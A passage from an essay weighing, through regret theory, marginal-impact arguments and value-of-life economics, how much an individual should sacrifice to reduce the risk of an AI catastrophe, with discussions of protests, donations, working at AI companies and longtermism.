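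The rule has little to do with feelings, which is clearer when options can be mixed. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) proves that when it is unclear which of two options is better, minimax regret always favours a mixture if mixing is possible. A health service can mix two treatments by giving each to some of its patients. One person choosing between full-time work and nothing would have to toss a weighted coin. With the scores above, it should come up "full-time" about 69% of the time, which reduces her largest average regret from 40 to about 28. But she tosses it only once. If it comes up "nothing" and her effort would have mattered, she falls short by the full 90 points, and the lower average would be little comfort.

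### Regret as one cost among others

Avoiding regret can be one consideration among several. In 1982 David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in separate work, developed regret theory to explain why people's choices about uncertain sums of money often depart from expected utility, which is expected value with each result scored by how much the person wants it. Bell proposed that people care about money but also dislike learning later that another choice would have paid better, and that some will accept less money to avoid this.

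In regret theory, a result is worth less if a rejected option would have turned out better, and more if it would have turned out worse. The decision-maker then multiplies each adjusted value by its probability and adds up the results as usual. Bell thought this might be good advice as well as a good description of behaviour, since regret is unpleasant and a person may reasonably give something up to avoid it.

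Under this theory, even intense regret counts for little if it is unlikely. With a 1% chance that her effort matters, the woman's expected value is 99 for doing nothing and 84.55 for modest work. To make modest work the better choice, the regret of having done nothing would have to subtract more than 1,445 points, over 14 times the value of the best result in the table, even if modest work left her with no regret. If the pain of regret is proportional to how far a result falls short, it never changes which option is best, because it increases every difference between the options by the same factor. It can change the ranking only if large shortfalls hurt disproportionately more than small ones.

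Her own regret would also be a very small part of what is bad about an AI catastrophe. Suppose a pill could prevent her from ever feeling regret about AI. If avoiding regret were her real reason for volunteering, she could take it and stay at home. Most people who worry about AI would think this missed the point, because they want the catastrophe not to happen.

### Regret, guilt, remorse and agent-regret

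Some people who say they fear regret probably fear guilt. Regret in the broad sense is a wish that something had gone differently, and people can feel it about a war that ended before they were born. Guilt involves the belief that one did something wrong. Remorse is close to guilt but centres on the people one harmed, and it usually brings a wish to repair the damage. Writers define these terms slightly differently.

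The British philosopher Bernard Williams described another feeling, agent-regret, in his essay "Moral Luck". In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees it wishes it hadn't happened, but only the driver feels agent-regret, because he was the one who did it. Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who felt no worse than a bystander, even though we would also tell the driver he wasn't to blame.

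After an AI catastrophe, an engineer who had helped to train the system responsible could feel agent-regret even if she had acted carefully and in good faith. A primary school teacher who never volunteered would have played no such part, but she could feel grief and wish she had tried. She would have reason to feel guilty only if she had owed some help and withheld it. So if she wants to avoid guilt, she first has to find out what she owes. If she does owe help, that duty is already a reason to act, and the prospect of guilt is at most a further incentive.

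People can also regret their own choices in two ways. A father who gives two evenings a week to a campaign may wish he had never joined, or he may be sorry about the bedtimes he missed and still think he chose rightly. The second kind of regret is milder, and no plan avoids it, because every plan gives up something good. Feeling it doesn't mean the plan was a mistake.

### Being glad afterwards

People often make big decisions by imagining how they will look back on them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where this works. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, sees that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. But a 14-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and it will be perfectly reasonable for her to be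 glad that the child exists. It clearly doesn't follow that she should get pregnant.

Harman argues that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now. The reasoning depends on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if a person can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something, at a time when she will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, she should prefer it already. Harman thinks this principle is false because people come to love new people in the meantime. At 20, the mother is reasonably glad she had her child because she loves him, even if waiting would have made her life much better. At 14, she has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

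If she waits, she will love a different child, so she will be glad either way. Harman argues that she can still go wrong, because one choice can be much worse than the other. Picking the choice that would make her gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet having the child would make Mary gladder, because she would love it intensely, whereas deciding against it would leave her only mildly satisfied at having been sensible.

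People who change careers to work on AI risk are in a similar position. After ten years, a woman who did so may have met her closest friends, and perhaps her husband, through the work, and may find it hard to imagine having been anyone else. She will probably be glad she did it, but she might have been as glad of a life spent teaching. The same problem affects what experienced activists tell newcomers. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child can rely on what parents tell her, but also considers the objection that parents' love for their children may distort what they say. A newcomer would learn more by asking activists how they spend their weeks, what they gave up and what their work changed than by asking whether they are glad they did it.

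Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is right, because what will make a person glad is often what makes the choice right. The evidence fails if the gladness would be unreasonable or come from misleading information. It also fails if the gladness would come from loving someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

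She leaves open a principle closer to the regret argument, and none of her cases refutes it: people should do something if they know they will reasonably be glad if they do it and reasonably regret it if they don't. But someone deciding how much to give to reducing AI risk doesn't know either of these things, because their later feelings will depend on whether a catastrophe comes and whether their work seems to have helped.

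### When regret becomes impossible

R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher at Berkeley, takes the point about love further. In *Précis of The view from Here* (2016), he defines "all-in regret" as a preference that the past had been different, strong enough that the person would change it if she could. He argues that our attachments can rule this out. A young mother who loves her child is committed to affirming the child's existence and whatever was necessary for it, including her decision to conceive. She therefore can't have all-in regret about that decision, even if it was wrong when she made it.

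Suppose a man turns down a policy job in Washington that he ought to have taken, stays in Leeds, and there meets the woman with whom he has a daughter. If Wallace is right, the man will never fully regret turning the job down, because if he had taken it, his daughter would not exist. The regret argument predicts that he will feel deep regret, but he won't, even though he made the wrong choice. An activist who loves the movement that shaped her life might likewise be unable to regret joining it, even if it achieved nothing.

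Wallace insists that being unable to regret a decision doesn't make it right in retrospect. He applies this to another of Williams's cases, a painter based on Gauguin who abandons his family for his art and later can't regret it. Williams had suggested that success might later justify such a choice. If Wallace is right, the painter's attachment to his work explains why he feels no regret but doesn't justify what he did to his family. The same would apply to a father who left his children to campaign against AI companies and later felt at peace about it.

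Wallace's full theory is hard to accept. He concludes that people who love anyone may be committed to affirming historical atrocities, because without those atrocities the people they love would never have been born. *Regrettable experiences and the affirmation of life* (López, 2023) describes this as a schism between what people affirm and what they judge to be good. It seems possible to love a daughter and still wish, all things considered, that a war had never happened, even knowing her grandparents met because of it. But the objection to the regret argument needs only Harman's more modest and very plausible claim that love can make a person reasonably glad of a choice that was a mistake.

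### What imagined regret is good for

Imagining regret can still help a person find out what she cares about. In his *Replies* to critics, Wallace says that valuing something partly means being disposed to feel anxious when it is in danger and sad when it is damaged. So if a woman feels sick when she imagines a catastrophe that she did nothing to prevent, she has probably learned that she cares about the people who would die and wants to have helped them. She already had that reason to help, and imagining regret only made her notice it, just as Harman realized that she should work on her paper by thinking about tomorrow.

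She gets better evidence if she imagines more than the one scene that frightens her. She can also picture herself at 60 in a world where no catastrophe came, with grown-up children she hardly knows, and notice whether that feels worse. Then she can imagine that other people prevented the catastrophe while she stayed at home. If she feels only relief, she mostly wants people to be safe and may not care much who does the work. If she feels left out, part of what she wants is to be among the people who saved the world. That wish is common and forgivable, but it doesn't make her help more needed.

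## How much difference one person makes

Whether someone's help is needed depends on what would happen without it. The marginal effect of a person, an hour or a dollar is the difference one more makes, given what everyone else already does. People often overestimate their own marginal effect by crediting themselves with an equal share of what their group achieves.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed why it is a mistake to measure your impact by your share of a group's result. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can lift them out by standing together on a platform. Three are already there. A woman who joins them can claim a quarter of the result, or 25 lives. But a fifth person will step up if she doesn't, so the miners will live either way, and she could save ten other people on her own by going elsewhere. If she chooses by her share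 of the credit, she will join the platform, and those ten people will die without any more miners being saved.

### One letter among thousands

People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate their effect. A teacher might reason that her letter about AI can't matter because her senator will get thousands of them. But if no single letter mattered, it would be hard to see how thousands could change a vote.

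Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), answers her with the example of a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Only every twenty-fifth purchase triggers a new order, which causes the deaths of 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, an average of one death per purchase. The senator may also change her vote only after receiving a certain number of letters. Suppose that number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5,000, and 3,000 other people write. The teacher's letter then has a 1-in-5,000 chance of changing the senator's vote.

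Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat and farmers ignore small changes in demand, so a customer may have good reason to think she is nowhere near a threshold. Politics has slack too. If the senator has a safe seat and would need 100,000 letters, it makes no difference whether she gets 3,000 or 3,001. The average effect is a good guide to the marginal effect only when a person can't tell whether the threshold is close.

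Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and about 1 in 10 million in a few of the closest states. Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore chances this small when the result affects a whole country, and engineers who design nuclear reactors would agree.

Some outcomes may have no exact threshold. Kagan argued that if a thousand contributions make a difference together, at least one of them must make a difference by itself. Julia Nefsky replied that this doesn't follow when the outcome is vague. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing all of them does. Public concern about AI could be vague in the same way, so that no single conversation turns an indifferent public into a worried one.

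In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that a person can help bring about a result even if her own act doesn't change it. Her act can help if the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act as she does. This explains why joining a large campaign need not be pointless. The argument is less useful to someone deciding whether to give one evening a week or five, because both count as helping. To compare them, she needs at least a rough estimate of what the extra evenings would change.

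### One in ten million

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people working full-time for a year would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%, if all their efforts helped. Each person would then reduce the risk by an average of one in a million.

The next person to join will probably achieve less than the average. Others have already taken the most useful work, and if she hadn't joined, someone else would have done part of her work. Halving the figure to allow for both gives one in two million.

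Some efforts also make things worse. If 60% help and 40% do equal harm, the harm cancels most of the good and leaves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of it. The whole calculation is:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0000001

So a year of her work cuts the risk by one in ten million. At the same rate, a year of volunteering one evening a week would cut it by about one in 130 million.

Most people would change nothing and a few would change a lot, rather than each person making the world very slightly safer. Her year might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of altering some government decision, and that change might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Together these give her a 1-in-10-million chance of preventing it, which can still be worth a great deal when billions of lives are at stake.

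| Change to one input | Effect of a year's work on the risk |
|---|---|
| None | cuts it by 1 in 10 million |
| The 10,000 people achieve two points instead of one | cuts it by 1 in 5 million |
| No diminishing returns and no replacement | cuts it by 1 in 5 million |
| 70% of efforts help | cuts it by 1 in 5 million |
| 55% of efforts help | cuts it by 1 in 20 million |
| 50% of efforts help | none |
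| 45% of efforts help | raises it by 1 in 20 million |

The share of efforts that help matters most. Raising it from 60% to 70% does as much good as doubling what all 10,000 people achieve, and lowering it to 50% reduces the benefit to zero. Below 50%, she would do more good by not taking part. Even at 60%, the benefit would be zero if a harmful effort did one and a half times as much damage as a helpful one does good.

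The one-point figure is arguably more uncertain. Nobody knows whether 10,000 people would cut the risk by a tenth of a point or by five points, a fiftyfold difference in the result. But this uncertainty can't turn her help into harm, and she can do little about it. She has more control over whether her own work is the kind that helps.

### Helpers who do harm

Some people in the field are more pessimistic than assuming that 40% of efforts do harm. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped to build the largest funder of AI safety, has said he tends to think the odds that his own work does more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49. At exactly 51 to 49, the one in ten million in the example becomes one in 100 million.

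People trying to reduce AI risk can do harm by accident. A badly written law can concentrate power or fail to address the worst dangers. Research meant to make AI safe can also make it easier to sell, which speeds up the companies. Campaigners can turn the issue into a fight between political parties. Worry about AI risk also contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now racing to build the most powerful systems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, who compares this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

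Violence is the clearest example of one person doing harm. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attack endangered people and tied peaceful campaigners to a crime they condemned.

Campaigners disagree about much more ordinary choices. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people worried about extinction need allies who care about jobs, children and surveillance, because Congress will listen to whoever is organised. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such an alliance would drop extinction from its demands and waste the trust that experts now have. Each could count the other's plan among the 40%, and neither has measurements to settle the disagreement.

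In June 2026, Elias Schmied concluded from this uncertainty that people trying to improve the long-term future should, other things being equal, try less hard. They often don't know whether they are helping or harming, he argued, so they need to judge their own work carefully. Trying very hard makes this more difficult, because people who push towards a goal distort the evidence to justify it and have less time to reflect. He thinks the argument is weaker for charities that treat disease now, since they can be more confident that they are helping.

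Suppose a woman's work does as much harm when it goes wrong as good when it helps. If she doubles her hours and the strain on her judgement lowers the chance that her work helps from 60% to 55%, the net benefit of each hour falls by half, so she achieves no more than before. If the chance falls only to 59%, she achieves 80% more.

Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth. Schmied says he doesn't know how much weight his argument should get, and that there may be stronger arguments for trying harder. One commenter agreed with him but thought "trying less hard" was the wrong description, because checking one's own reasoning also takes effort. The commenter thought the danger was charging in a fixed direction. Schmied answered that a conscious effort to be objective may not be enough. Another reader rejected his more speculative suggestion that people can hardly separate what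 they want from what they believe, arguing that wants, unlike beliefs, are about what isn't yet true.

The commenter's version is more useful. A volunteer who works ten hours a week, including one hour talking to people who think her campaign is a mistake, has probably protected her judgement better than someone who works five hours and talks only to allies. Schmied's argument is strongest against plans that leave no time for such conversations, or that would make it very painful to discover a mistake. Someone who has given up a career and most of her friends for a campaign has a lot to lose by concluding that it does harm.

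### Whether to work at an AI company

People who do safety work inside the leading AI companies may find it hardest to tell whether they are helping. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked them to leave. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, addressed to his former students and others who learned from his work, Bengio (2026) grants that insiders have much more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

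Bengio also admits that for years he played down the danger of his own research because he wanted to keep doing it. He was well placed to understand the technology, yet he showed the distortion that Schmied describes. He also has an interest in the present dispute because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made the opposite move a year earlier. After almost seven years at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, he joined Anthropic to help decide what character and principles Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He says that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and he thinks Anthropic itself could play a serious part in the disaster.

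His case for joining is that AI companies can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as showing rivals how to test for danger and sharing any credible evidence they find. He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that this doesn't settle his own decision, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm if her presence makes things better.

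That is the right comparison for anyone in his position, and Bengio doesn't really answer it in his letter. Even if Anthropic makes the world more dangerous, it might do so slightly less with Carlsmith there. But the comparison is easy to abuse. An engineer who speeds up the next model can say that someone else would do it if she left. If that excuses the harm she does, it also reduces her credit for any good she does in the same job, because her replacement would have done most of that too. To claim more credit, she has to show that she would do the job differently, for instance by refusing to sign off on a test result that her replacement would accept.

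Carlsmith agrees with the objection that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on safety, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. To stay free to speak, he agreed with the company that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there. He also recognises that his views may drift towards those of his colleagues, so he plans to keep talking to people who disagree. He says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing what he wants.

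Money is the hardest of these to deal with. Under Carlsmith's post, a commenter argued that someone who judges whether an AI is safe should not lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had only a tiny influence on him compared with his friends, his status and the wish not to hurt anyone's feelings. A third person pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, partly to donate the proceeds and partly for his own security and his family. He plans to give them up later if he comes to think he should, though the shares might affect his judgement about that.

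Resigning from an AI company can do some good. Joe Benton, who quit Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to work from outside, at METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, whatever its intentions. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days later, important staff who had stayed publicly endorsed his warning, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. His departure drew attention, and their agreement made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Later resignations would probably attract less attention.

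The case for leaving is strongest for people whose main work is to make AI more capable, particularly if they can't name anything they would do differently from a replacement. Someone with rare skills in safety research and the courage to object has a better reason to stay. She could decide in advance what would make her quit and tell a friend outside the company, so that someone else can also judge whether it has happened.

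### What protests and letters achieve

Most people deciding how much to do will never have such a job, but they can join a protest or write to a politician. Researchers have measured the effects of both on other issues.

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because protests draw larger crowds where more people already support the cause. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues dealt with this problem by using rainfall. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending. Because rain that day was unrelated to politics, the researchers could compare places where it kept people at home with similar places that stayed dry. In the dry places, rallies were larger and the movement was stronger afterwards. Republicans won more votes there in the 2010 elections, and members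 of Congress voted more conservatively. The researchers estimated that each extra protester led to between seven and fourteen extra Republican votes.

This is a large effect for one afternoon, but the estimate is for the founding event of a movement with rich donors and a television network behind it. The method also has a weakness, because it assumes that rain on the day affected later politics only through the size of the rallies. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has collected nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather. The Tea Party study checked for some of these, for instance by testing whether rain on other April days had similar effects.

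Protests can also backfire. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. He used differences in rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and estimated that they moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough to decide the election.

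Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get calls from constituents about a bill against bullying in schools. Those who got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. That is the combined effect of all the calls to a legislator. If 50 people call one legislator, each adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of one vote, and one vote seldom decides a bill. Calls about AI may also move fewer votes, because AI companies lobby much harder than opponents of anti-bullying bills do.

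Even so, a quarter of a point is a large effect for a ten-minute call, and a person who makes one call a month gives up almost nothing. Her hundredth call to the same office would almost certainly do less than her first, and the results don't show otherwise.

No comparable experiment on an AI campaign seems to exist yet. The campaign group ControlAI briefed British politicians one by one, and by December 2025 more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Some might have backed it anyway, and getting politicians to sign is much easier than getting a law passed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Safety campaigners had opposed the plan, but so had state governors, attorneys general and children's groups, and nobody can say which of them made the difference.

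Street protests about AI have been small. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, Transformer reports. One more person is a noticeable addition to a crowd of 60, but a crowd of 61 may still be too small to make the evening news. If protests only work above a certain size, early marchers achieve little on the day, and the value of their effort depends on whether it helps bring a larger crowd next time.

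### The people and money already there

The AI safety field has far fewer people than the 10,000 in the invented example. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked in it full-time, roughly 600 of them in technical research and the rest in policy, governance and advocacy. This count excludes part-time workers, and the field has grown since then. A newcomer can usually make more difference in a small field because more of the useful work has not yet been done.

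She may not be able to get a job, though. Research fellowships, the usual way into the field, are expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Meanwhile METR, which has a staff of 35, can't fill posts that pay up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money it needs but is short of people, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Organisations turn away beginners because they lack experienced staff who can lead projects and supervise others.

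The right allowance for replacement therefore varies widely from person to person. A new graduate who wins a fellowship place has probably displaced someone almost as good, so halving her effect still overstates it. If an experienced manager or security engineer takes a post that has been empty for six months, halving would understate the effect. The teacher who would have to retrain for two years is closer to the graduate, unless she finds work that uses what she already knows, such as explaining AI to school boards.

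Funding has grown faster than staff. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals double-count some grants between funders, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. More than half of the 2026 money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Even allowing for large errors, a $1,000 donation is a much smaller share of the total than it was a year ago.

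Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 could make the difference one donor makes even smaller. The company has set aside shares for a charitable fund, and it adds to the shares its employees pledge to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values these together at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. If AI safety got 1% of that in a single year, it would add $1.4 billion, more than three-quarters of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

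Little of this money has reached anyone yet. Pollard (2026) explains in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that nobody knows which causes they will choose. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for a share. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all their shares, and the charitable fund has no timetable for making grants. Campaigners also remember that a large promised source of AI safety funding disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Some people had already quit their jobs to start projects that relied on such funding.

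Small donors do better to give before the new money arrives, because a group that would close in February can't use a grant that comes in June. But if the group would have found another funder anyway, the donor has only saved that funder some money, which the funder can give to its next choice. The donor is then in the position of Parfit's fifth rescuer. Donors can check for this by asking a group what it will do if they don't give.

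Some projects that reviewers endorse still go unfunded. In 2026, one fund hosted by Manifund received 581 applications for the $1 million it had to give. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, at an average of about $30,000 each. A dozen people giving $2,500 each could have funded one more. Large funders often find it expensive to assess projects of this size, whereas a donor who knows the applicant may be able to judge one quickly.

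Political work may be another gap, though it is closing in places. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favouring AI safety became a major source of campaign money in the 2026 US elections, while their main opponent reported no new donations for a quarter. Anthropic alone gave $40 million during the year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Another $100 would hardly matter there, but it could matter more to the small grassroots groups that Gates describes, if they are as short of money as they say.

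The new wealth can't easily replace money from people with no stake in the industry. A group that wants to stop Anthropic from building superintelligence may not want to depend on Anthropic's shareholders, and the shareholders may not want to fund it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement behind much of this giving is already too close to the AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, one of the funders on Manifund's list, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Groups with the same policy will still need outside donors after the spring, and a few hundred dollars from a teacher may make more difference to them than to a research institute that Anthropic's employees are likely to support.

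## What a small cut in risk is worth to you and to everyone

Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death, for instance when they decide whether to build a safer road junction. We can use the same price to estimate what a year's work is worth if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in ten million, the figure from the invented example.

Economists call this price the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay to be safer, or from their behavior, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 to run an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they receive $10 million, and on average the added risk kills one of them, so the value of a statistical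 life is $10 million. This figure only describes how people trade money against small risks, and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for their life. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, but $10 million is a common round number.

### What a country should spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, but people could spread the cost over several years. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, the amount is roughly 5–10% of income a year. This doesn't account for how well the spending reduces the risk.

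Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their normal activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. Jones says the comparison has many limitations, and he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

In his more careful model, a typical person divides their income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk, and after ten years a single danger either kills everyone or passes. In the main version, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

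Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), which is more than 160 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In the main version, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending worked a fifth as well, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep it. They would also do better to keep it if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Someone who trusts the lowest forecasts of AI risk can therefore accept Jones's method and still reject his conclusion.

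Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a conference in 2025. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* he praises the paper as bold but doubts its parallel with Covid, where the deaths and costs were clear. With AI, the danger is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also suspects that surveys of AI researchers overstate the risk, partly because of how the questions are framed.

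Another of Lashkari's objections is harder to answer. Jones treats safety as something a country can buy separately while AI development carries on, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also change that development. Slowing AI down might cost little money and still delay a cure for a disease. Jones's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on safety, but better evidence that people alive today should give up a lot to avoid even a 1% risk, if they have a way to reduce it.

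### One dollar for her, $820 million for everyone

Now suppose one woman works full-time for a year and cuts the risk by one in ten million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, her own chance of dying falls by the same amount. At $10 million a life, that is worth $1 to her, or $4 if she counts her husband and two children. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, so she could reduce her own risk just as much by driving 50 miles less that year.

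But everyone else's risk falls too. With 8.2 billion people alive, a cut of one in ten million saves 820 lives on average. At an assumed value of $1 million each, that is worth $820 million. The assumed value is lower than the American figure because people in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety. Their lives matter just as much, and anyone who prefers $10 million for everyone can multiply the last column below by ten.

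| A year's work cuts the risk by | Worth to her | Lives saved on average | Worth to everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | 820 | $820 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | a tenth of a cent | 0.82 | $820,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | a thousandth of a cent | 0.008 | $8,200 |

Suppose the year costs her $60,000 in lost pay. For the world as a whole, that is well worth it if she cuts the risk by one in ten million, but not if she cuts it by only one in a trillion. At one in ten billion, the benefit is still more than 13 times the cost, but donating the money may do more good. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, she could keep her job, donate the $60,000 and save 12 people instead of an expected 0.82. Working on AI saves more lives than the donation only if she cuts the risk by more than about 1 in 680 million. If her work instead raises the risk, the same calculations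 show how much harm it does.

She has almost no self-interested reason to make a sacrifice. Even if she were a thousand times as effective as in the example, a year's work would be worth only $1,000 to her. Someone who says she is campaigning to save her own life has either greatly overestimated her influence or, more likely, also cares about other people. The case for a large sacrifice has to rest on concern for others, and whether she has a duty to make one is a separate question.

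### Why taxes and laws work better than volunteers

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they contributed to it, and if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Street lighting is one example. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is another, because it protects people who did nothing as well as those who gave up their careers. If everyone acts only for themselves, far too little gets done, even though everyone would be better off if they all contributed.

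A tax can solve this. If a government programme cost each of 340 million Americans $100 and cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the cut would be worth $10,000 to each of them. A woman who donated $100 to the programme on her own would get about three thousandths of a cent's worth of safety for herself. A purely selfish person would refuse to donate but still vote for the tax, because it also collects everyone else's $100.

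Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about real policies. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low value for each life and a steep discount for delay, they estimate the benefit to Americans at $646 billion. They conclude that even entirely self-interested Americans should want the government to do more. However, nobody has tested the 0.1-point estimate, and most of the money would go to measures against pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI.

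The same problem arises between countries, since each would rather leave the expense to the others. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

AI companies face a version of this problem too. Jones told Gilson that the race between them is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so it may as well keep racing. A law that binds all of them would remove this reason to keep racing. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

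A volunteer will therefore usually do more good by helping to pass a law than by trying to make up for the lack of one. But campaigning for a law is also a public good, because people who didn't campaign would benefit from the law just as much. Selfish people will leave the campaigning to others, so people who care about others have to start it. Still, passing a law requires only some of the public to give a little time, and everyone has to contribute once it passes.

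### Counting people who don't exist yet

None of these sums includes future people. If AI kills everyone, they will never be born, and some philosophers think this would be by far the greatest loss. Longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of what we do now are among the most important things about it. Some longtermists think there could be 10^30 future people or more. With numbers that large, almost any cut in the risk outweighs almost any loss to people alive today.

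Shulman and Thornley object that voters in a democracy would never accept the cost of giving so much weight to future people. It could require governments to build colonies deep underground, where residents would live permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. But even counting just one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises the best level of spending in Jones's model from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

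In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the higher the risk of extinction, the harder it is to defend placing an enormous value on reducing it. His simplest model, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged.

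1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, an increase of fr.
2. If humanity survives, this century and all later ones are worth v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v ÷ r.
3. The gain is therefore fr × (v ÷ r) = fv.

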